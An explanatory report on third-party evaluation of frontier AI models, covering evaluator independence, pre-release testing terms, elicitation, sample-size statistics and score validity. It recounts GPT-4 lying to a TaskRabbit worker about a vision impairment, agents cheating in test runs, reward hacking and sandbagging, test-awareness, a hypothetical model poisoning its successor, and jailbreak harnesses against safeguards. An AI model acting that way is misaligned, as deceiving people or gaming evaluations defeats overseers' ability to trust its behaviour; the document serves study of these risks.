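# Independent third-party evaluation of frontier AI models, and the part of academic and open-source experts

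## What is a third-party evaluation of a frontier model, and why have one?

A third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model is a test of the model, or an examination of the safety practices around it, by people outside the company that built it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, though writers define the boundary slightly differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

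The company that trains a model, called the developer, also decides when to release it and does most of the testing for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Outsiders mostly take part by invitation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on companies voluntarily working with third-party evaluators.

### What an evaluation measures

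Many evaluations measure a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do on its own or for a person who means harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how this British government body, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models. Its staff ask a model sets of questions and have another model grade the answers against expert-written rubrics. They also give the model software tools and have it search a target computer system for a hidden item called a "flag". Specialists test the model directly, for instance by trying to get its help with each step of a crime. The Institute also studies whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

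A low score on any of these may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester's elicitation fell short. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. After its first year, the Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker might.

A model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep it from helping with harm, need their own tests. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.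 Evaluators sometimes also need a version of the model with the safeguards off, because in ordinary use a capable model with strong safeguards can look as harmless as one with no dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested the company's models with and without safeguards.

Evaluations also measure the model's own tendencies, meaning what it does when it could behave well or badly. Gray Swan sets AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which the agent cheats; Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. One concern about such figures, reported by Axios, is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere. Terms also vary. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves "safety evaluation" for measures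 of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and excludes capability tests. Under that definition, a reader can learn little from a good safety score about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

Finally, an evaluator can examine the company, including how well it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and who approves a release. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone cannot settle questions of safety, since a model can do harm without being released. They also found that outside assessments rarely covered these company practices.

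Developers use the results to apply a safety framework, a published policy that matches safeguards to model capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, describes the usual procedure. The developer first checks whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then reports the tests and safeguards in a system card, a document released with the model. The card may summarize outsiders' results, though Brundage and colleagues found some cards that left out the methods and some that did not name the evaluators.

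### Who counts as a third party

The developer's own teams carry out the assessments that its safety framework requires. Sometimes they bring in a specialist, such as a virologist, who reports only to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation" and describes it as tailored testing for internal use. It adds knowledge, but the public learns only what the developer passes on. An independent third party chooses its own methods, reaches its own judgement, and can tell others what it found.

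Many real evaluators fall somewhere between the hired specialist and the independent critic, and the literature has no settled vocabulary for them. Four papers on auditing, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), *AI auditing* (2024) and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), sort the same people in four different ways:

| Work | An outside firm that the developer hires | An outsider with no contract |
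|---|---|---|
| *Outsider Oversight* | Third-party audit, but also "internal oversight", because of the contract | "External oversight", which by convention is not an audit |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External auditor | Third-party auditor |
| *AI auditing* | Internal auditor | External auditor |
| *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* | Self-assessment, unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest | External evaluation, but an audit only with formal access to the system |

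Outsiders can seldom access an unreleased model without an agreement with the developer, so the rule in *AI auditing* would classify nearly every pre-release evaluation as internal. OpenAI's terms show why someone might want such a strict rule. Its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, though some decline it, and reviews and approves what they publish.

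OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Security Institute all use "third party" more loosely, for people outside the developer, and this is now the common usage for frontier models. Under this usage, independence is a matter of degree. An evaluator under contract to the developer can still be independent, but readers need to know who chose the tests, who saw the results first and who could withhold them. AEF-1 is one attempt to set such conditions. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR contributed to the standard and is itself among the best-known evaluators. The looser usage even covers evaluators who work inside the developer, the subject of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

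### Evaluations, reviews and audits

An evaluator who tests a model produces new evidence about it, while a reviewer judges whether the evidence the developer has already gathered supports the developer's conclusion. The reviewer might rerun tests whose results fell close to a threshold, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The reviewer may also check the whole argument from test results to release decision for weak inferences.

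OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The concern was that someone would train the model further for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI did that training itself to see how dangerous the result could be, then spent several weeks taking outside assessors through its methods and data. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI argued for a review on the grounds that few groups outside the major developers could have run the experiment. That is plausible, but a reviewer who examines only the design of a test will not catch mistakes made in running it, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

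METR publishes both model evaluation reports and reviews of developers' risk assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the two separately. The evaluation reports it lists include one on GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026 and one on Claude Opus 5.5 from September.

An audit examines more than an evaluation does, and checks what it finds against fixed criteria. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast made the same contrast, saying that an audit might look at a company's practices and how its staff operate, as well as at what the model does. According to Brundage and colleagues, no frontier developer had been audited in this full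 sense by the end of 2025. The closest example they found was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and they placed that review on the lowest of four levels of assurance.

### The case for outsiders

The most familiar argument for third-party evaluation is that developers have an interest in a good result. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product or spend money on safeguards while its competitors carry on. This can matter even if nobody falsifies anything. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early, and they point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where self-certification let commercial pressure override safety. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* compares AI models to medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under a framework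 set by the US Food and Drug Administration. Because drug companies conduct those trials themselves, the analogy makes a good case for outside rules but a weaker one for outside testers.

Even a developer with no bad incentives would have blind spots. People who have worked together on a model for months share assumptions about how it might fail, and Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close teams keep their doubts to themselves. OpenAI gives a similar reason for outside evaluation, which is protection against "self-confirmation". Tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provide some direct evidence, since they found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

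Outsiders may also know things that the developer does not. An AI company may employ few virologists and has little access to classified information about weapons, which is one reason the AI Security Institute gives for government testing. Developers know their own systems best, though, and can run some experiments that most outsiders cannot, as the gpt-oss case shows.

The remaining argument is about public trust. Customers, insurers, investors and governments have to make decisions about models they cannot examine, and they give limited weight to a developer's claims about the safety of its own product. They can give more weight to an outside finding if they can see who made it and how. But an outside evaluation does not certify that a model is safe. Even the AI Security Institute, which has good reason to favor third-party evaluation, judged the science too young to give confident assurance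 that a system is safe, and described an evaluation as a snapshot of capabilities and vulnerabilities.

Developers accept much of this. As the Frontier Model Forum states their position, outside assessment complements internal safety processes and corporate governance but does not replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply. Hardly anyone disputes that, and Brundage and colleagues also write that auditing complements internal work. The disagreement is over who sets the terms of an assessment. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results, and give them only the minimum information necessary. The Forum also allows that sufficiently independent employees could do some of this work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who define their own criteria, widen the inquiry when they find something,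 and have deep access to non-public information.

### From GPT-4 to the end of 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges that they came mostly from English-speaking, Western countries and that the choice of experts probably affected which risks they looked for.

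One participant was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. Beth Barnes, who worked on evaluations there, had left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she believed a neutral third party should be developing such tests, TIME reported. In March 2023 she described ARC as a third-party evaluator working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. ARC had chosen to study the danger that a model could gain resources and evade human control.

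ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. It then gave the model tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server or running a phishing attack on a particular person. In one trial, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. But ARC could not train the model further and tested only earlier versions. The version OpenAI released had improved in some of the areas that had limited them. OpenAI's document states that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

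Little followed this promising start. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seems to have had no special access to new models for about a year. In the spring of 2024, only one recent case was publicly known of a developer giving a specialist evaluation body access before release. Google DeepMind had apparently let the British institute test Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with safety training and filters in place and without being able to fine-tune it. Anthropic said its work with METR had required significant science and engineering support.

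Developers continued to use outside red teamers, individual experts who probe a model for flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 of them, from 29 countries, between March and June 2024. Red teaming takes less work than an evaluation, for which a team brings tests it may have spent thousands of hours building.

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The wording on outside involvement was much softer. Under the text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), risk assessments should consider the results of external evaluations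 "as appropriate", and companies should explain "how, if at all," outside parties are involved. A company could therefore meet the commitments without involving any outside party, and binding legal duties came only later.

Towards the end of 2024, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published its own report on o1. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that the wider community could not corroborate the pre-release evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and Gryphon, and that the British institute had published results for several models without naming them. Since 2018, researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks that anyone could have rerun, but as of March 2024 evaluations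 of state-of-the-art models had used only 12 of them.

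## Who evaluates frontier models from outside, and who is left out?

In 2023, a developer that wanted outsiders to test a model for dangerous capabilities had few options. By late 2026, it could choose among specialist non-profits, security companies, government institutes and a large consultancy. University researchers and open-source groups also evaluate models, but mostly after release, when they no longer need the developer's invitation.

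### The evaluators that developers invite

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its older work measures what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has looked at whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and stop them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, and it advises the European Union's AI Office on loss of control.

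Apollo Research, which tested o1 for deceptive behaviour in 2024, works on similar risks. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor while it is still used only inside the company that built it. SecureBio works on biological threats, and Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can attack computer systems. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has announced an evaluation related to mental health. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites it as an early use of the AEF-1 standard.

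In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the company's evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026) considered the four assessors credible choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

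Accenture differs from the others on these lists. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consultancy's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Anthropic values the practical knowledge Accenture has gained from helping companies and governments use AI. But that business could also count against Accenture, because the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess. A consultancy will find that harder to promise than a non-profit will.

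Government institutes, which test models before release by agreement with developers, also work together. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the members of an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

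Universities and open-source groups seldom appear on developers' lists, but evaluators of every kind use their work. EleutherAI, a non-profit that grew out of an online volunteer community, builds open models and tools for testing them. Academic teams write many of the benchmarks that institutes and companies run. They also do most of the work on subjects that specialist evaluators don't cover.

### Who looks at everyday harms?

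Those subjects include bias, privacy and the environmental cost of AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study by a coalition with members at Stanford, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and elsewhere, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. It covered seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. The researchers scored how much detail each source gave on each impact, from 0 for no reported evaluation to 3 for enough detail to properly understand what the evaluators had done.

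Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64 on scores measuring how much each source disclosed. The comparison is biased in favor of third-party evaluations, because the researchers found those papers by searching for evaluations on each of the seven subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed ones from that search, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. A high score also doesn't show that a test was good, since a report can describe a bad test in detail.

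Developers have cut back their reporting in some areas. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although they evidently knew how to do it. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us".

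Outsiders cannot fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing about them, because only the developer knows whom it employed and where. To estimate a model's carbon emissions, outsiders may need to know the location of a data centre that its owner will not disclose. Outsiders have also concentrated on popular models, first American and then Chinese, so less prominent ones get little scrutiny from anyone.

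Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute because those dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity, which was reasonable for their purpose. Two groups of outsiders are therefore examining the same models for largely different things, and the group with early access does not specialise in social impacts.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have covered too little to change what employers do. An employer can pass a narrow audit and cite it afterwards, even if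 the tool treats applicants unfairly in ways the audit did not cover. Similarly, an AI company could cite bioweapons tests by three respected evaluators even if nobody had tested its frontier model for discrimination.

### Kenya's part in a joint test

Evaluators who are included may still have little say over the work. In July 2025 nine members of the international network tested AI agents together. The report on the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by the United Kingdom on hacking.

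For Singapore's strand, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools an agent needed to attempt them. The full set had 156 tasks in each language, and nearly all the others came from public benchmarks. Kenyan staff also provided the Kiswahili version. Singapore then ran two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, as agents on its own testing platform. It gave the other institutes the records of each run and a guide to marking them. An agent passed if, for instance, it refused a fraudulent request or finished a harmless one without leaking anything.

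Kenyan reviewers graded the Kiswahili runs. The larger model passed 51% of its runs and the smaller one 20%. When the user's request was openly malicious, the two models together passed 23% of runs. The reviewers noticed that the larger model would share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them.

Two other models also marked the runs, to test whether AI could replace the human reviewers. In Kiswahili, these AI judges disagreed with the humans about 40% of the time. Across most categories of risk, they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. None of these figures is precise, since each model attempted each task only once per language, and Seah and colleagues were more interested in testing the method than the models. But an institute without Kiswahili speakers could have relied on the automated marks without knowing how often human reviewers would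 have disagreed with them.

### Who controls an evaluation?

Kenya contributed a good deal to this exercise and its staff co-authored the report, but nothing on record shows that Kenya ran a model, set the scoring rules or could repeat the test later. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* to argue that taking part in an evaluation is different from having authority over it.

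Their framework, PAAI, takes its name from power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what evaluators test and how, including which harms count and how to score the results. A team can hold some design authority by contributing tasks or languages, as Kenya did, while someone else sets the rules. Infrastructure authority is control over what the evaluation runs on: computing power, data, funding and access to the models. Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, such as for how long. Adequacy depends partly on technical rigour and partly on whether the test suits the place where people will use the model. An evaluator is independent if it needs no one's approval to choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the result and continue its work over time.

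The two kinds of authority combine in four ways. In "extractive collaboration", the evaluator has neither kind, or only a share in the design, and supplies data or labour to a project that others control. In "dependent innovation", it designs the evaluation but relies on other people's resources. In "constrained independence", it leads the design, holds at least part of the infrastructure, and is limited mainly by money and staff. In "execution without design", it runs tests that other people designed, as the EU AI Office did in the 2025 exercise on agents.

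Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources in detail, and kept twelve projects. Three researchers classified each project separately and then settled their disagreements.

| Configuration | Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
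| Extractive collaboration | Kenya's part in the network's multilingual exercise | External | External | None |
| | Kenya's part in the network's exercise on agents | Partial | External | Minimal |
| | Georgia Tech and Google Research test of medical models on African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| | Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound models, with scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
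| Dependent innovation | Uhura, science and truthfulness questions in six African languages | African | External | Partial |
| | AfroBench, 15 kinds of task across 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| | IrokoBench, three tasks in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| | Qhala's critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench | African | None used | Critique only |
| | Rwandan-led review of AI in higher education | African | None used | Analysis only |
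| Constrained independence | Lelapa AI's tests of its own small language model | African | Partial | Partial |
| | Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition | African | African | High |
| | SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets in five languages | African | African | High |

Computing power is not always what these teams lack. The Barcelona team did its work on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a foundation grant paid for. IrokoBench, by contrast, combined support from five short-term sources. None of the twelve teams documented access to a proprietary model before release or to its internals, so whatever they learned about such models came too late to affect the decision to release them.

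Adan and colleagues conclude from the table that independence follows infrastructure authority. They acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this, but point out that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. Their definitions guarantee that too, because even a team that controls both design and publication counts as only partially independent if it relies on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. The classification is also uneven. Lelapa AI, which ran on free Microsoft credits, counts as having partial infrastructure authority, while AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also relied on credits, count as having none.

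The study is more valuable as a record of who did what. The two projects with high independence did not need any company's closed model. Anyone who tests an unreleased frontier model needs the developer's permission, and the developer can refuse it next time. METR and Apollo Research would therefore also struggle to score above partial independence on the PAAI definitions. The researchers have not yet explored this implication for frontier models, though they plan to apply PAAI to evaluators in rich countries.

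To find out whether the pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues recorded the role of all ten institutes in the network's three published joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. The United States did both in the pilot, and Japan did both in the February exercise. Australia ran models in both 2025 exercises but led neither, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran models only in the July exercise. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three.

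Canada's place on that short list suggests that national wealth alone does not determine a country's role. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role, and the pilot report names only the leading institutes. Kenya's position is still unusual. It moved from marking answers to designing tasks between the two 2025 exercises, but of the four institutes that made substantial design contributions to the exercise on agents without leading it, only Kenya's ran no tests.

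Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise should lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. Participants should also get direct access to models and computing power on written, multi-year terms, and keep the right to use the datasets and tools they helped to build. A shared core of tests makes sense because results are easier to compare when one institute runs everything on one platform, but participants can run other tests too. In the exercise on agents, France and South Korea ran their own variations alongside the common set.

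### A few specialists or many evaluators?

Developers tend to favour a small number of well-qualified outsiders. Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts in frontier models and in how tests of them go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It will also show evaluators some information that it withholds from the public because criminals or competitors could use it. A leak becomes more likely as more people see this information. Each evaluator also takes up the developer's time, as Anthropic found when it first worked with METR. The Frontier Model Forum also lists an assessor's qualifications among the factors that affect how deeply a developer involves them.

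These are good reasons to limit who learns how a model might help build a weapon, or who works inside the company, but weaker reasons to limit who may query an unreleased model. OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-4o were a large, international group, and a Kiswahili speaker testing a model for fraud does not need confidential details of its training.

The case for more evaluators is partly about coverage. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Stanford HAI's account of a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, argues that third parties bring a range of expertise that better matches the range of ways people use AI. The joint exercise on agents offers some support. South Korea's institute compared 239 matched results in English and Korean and found that 50 passed in English but failed in Korean, while 9 did the reverse. Translation errors may account for part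 of the gap, but evaluators who tested only in English would have missed it.

A small group of evaluators may share affiliations as well as expertise. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have supported much of the work on AI safety. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar links among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropic organisation tied to the movement. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust oil-industry watchdogs with equivalent ties to BP and Shell.

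The essay gives no example of such a tie changing a finding, and it would be hard to staff an evaluator with people who understand frontier models but have never worked near a developer. The criticism does show that counting organisations is a poor way to measure variety, because five evaluators whose staff trained in the same places and worry about the same dangers may all overlook the same problem.

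More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI. The signatories take a position between the two. They want each developer to embed several organisations that have deep technical expertise but different viewpoints and subjects, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. They also want broader access for independent researchers who will never work inside a developer.

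This position is better because it limits the most sensitive work to a few people without letting them alone decide which harms matter. But a developer could easily carry it out badly by inviting a hundred more outsiders, giving each a narrow assignment and keeping the results to itself. Those outsiders would be in roughly the same position as Kenya in 2025. They would add something the developer could not get from its own contractors only if they chose some of the tests themselves, reran them on the next model, and published their findings.

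## How does a third-party evaluation before release work?

A pre-release evaluation begins when a developer chooses an evaluator and usually ends with a short summary in the system card. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model. The evaluation is instructive partly because its main measurement failed and METR explained why.

### Agreeing on the terms

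Anthropic wants expert evaluators who are also independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI returns to red teamers it has worked with before for safeguard testing because they already know its models and rules. This saves time, but an evaluator who wants another invitation has a reason not to offend the developer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side".

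The developer and the evaluator then agree on what the evaluator will do. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI described three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods; methodology reviews, like the one for gpt-oss; and "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field and answer a survey about it. For GPT-5, biologists worked through their own scenarios with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. They rated how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Specialists can notice things that a fixed set of questions would miss, but they may misjudge what a novice could do with the same advice.

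A test also needs a clear claim to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. An evaluator who gives every model the same simple setup can compare them fairly but may understate what the best one can do. METR mainly tested Sol's capabilities and did not test its alignment in depth, because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

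Before testing starts, the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. This lets the developer share technical details, but it can give the developer power over the report. OpenAI's assessors need its approval to publish, and it treats even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the Sol report only for confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

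### Delivering the model

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR used both through an API, which let it send requests to the models while they stayed on OpenAI's servers. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent.

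The developer may deliver the model too late for thorough testing. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, but did not state how long it had Sol. Four red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before its general release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share one connection with a usage cap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that even METR, Apollo Research and the American government's testers lack the time and access for rigorous work.

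A drawback of early delivery is that the developer may keep improving the model after the evaluator has finished, as ARC found with GPT-4. For GPT-5, METR tried to allow for this by also asking whether a little further development could make the model dangerous.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators too need privacy, because they have to keep their test questions secret. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, that model may score well only because it has memorized them. OpenAI sometimes agrees to retain none of an evaluator's data.

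### Drawing out the model's ability

Early evaluators mostly put questions to a model and graded the answers. An agent, by contrast, works through a task over many steps, and its success depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. In its playbook, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking exercises when the harness used "compaction", which preserves relevant information as the record of the work grows. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

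A model's score also depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, it is allowed to use. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound, and that they report the expected cost of each success. A model that breaks into a network once in 50 attempts is still dangerous if an attacker can afford 50 attempts.

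Safeguard tests need similar effort. For GPT-5.5, the Institute's testers used Codex to build a harness that applied the same jailbreak throughout a long hacking task. Simple prompts would have tested the safeguards only against a less determined attacker. OpenAI adds that an evaluator can also err by giving the simulated attacker more resources than a real one would have.

OpenAI now sends evaluators guidance on how to elicit its models' full capabilities, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. This should reduce the number of tests that fail for lack of a good harness. But evaluators then rely on the developer's advice about how to bring out its own model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could lower its model's score by withholding its best harness.

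### How many runs are enough?

A model may behave well in one run and badly in the next, so evaluators repeat their tests. Suppose that it misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. An evaluator who sees no failure in 300 runs can therefore rule out only failure rates above 1%. A model with a rate just below that would misbehave almost 10,000 times in a million similar tasks.

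Suppose an evaluator has two weeks and three billion tokens, and spends the first week setting up the tests. If each run lasts five and a half hours and the developer allows ten at a time, the evaluator can finish about 300 runs in the 168 hours of the second week, enough to use all the tokens at 10 million per run. Runs with more tokens might reveal more of the model's ability, but the evaluator could do fewer of them. The table gives the exact bounds if every run is clean.

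| Tokens per run | Total runs | Upper bound on the overall failure rate | Runs for each of ten scenarios | Upper bound for each scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 300 | 1% | 30 | 10% |
| 100 million | 30 | 10% | 3 | 63% |

To exclude an overall rate above 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs, or 30 billion tokens even at the smaller size.

The same arithmetic applies when the "failure" is a successful attack. The AI Security Institute gave Sol ten attempts at a simulated network called Doing Life, and the model never completed it. Ten attempts are too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, but the exact upper bound on its success rate is 26%, so the model might still succeed about once in every four attempts. It also reached step 21 of 23 three times, which is another reason not to conclude that it can't complete the network.

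Small samples also make comparisons between models less certain. On another network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. If the models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs of one task reveal little about other tasks. OpenAI's summary of another test by the Institute reports no confirmed sabotage of AI safety research but does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot work out how rare sabotage would have to be for the test to miss it.

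### Scoring a model that cheats

An evaluator has to check that the scores are valid before reporting them. OpenAI's playbook lists five hazards. A model may exploit a flaw in the test ("reward hacking"), refuse a task it could do, know the answers from its training data, or deliberately do badly ("sandbagging"). The test itself may also be broken, for example because a necessary file is missing.

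Reward hacking spoiled METR's measurement of Sol's time horizon, which METR estimates from a set of software tasks and the time people take to complete them. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person four hours. These estimates depend on the tasks used. When METR changed its task suite and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

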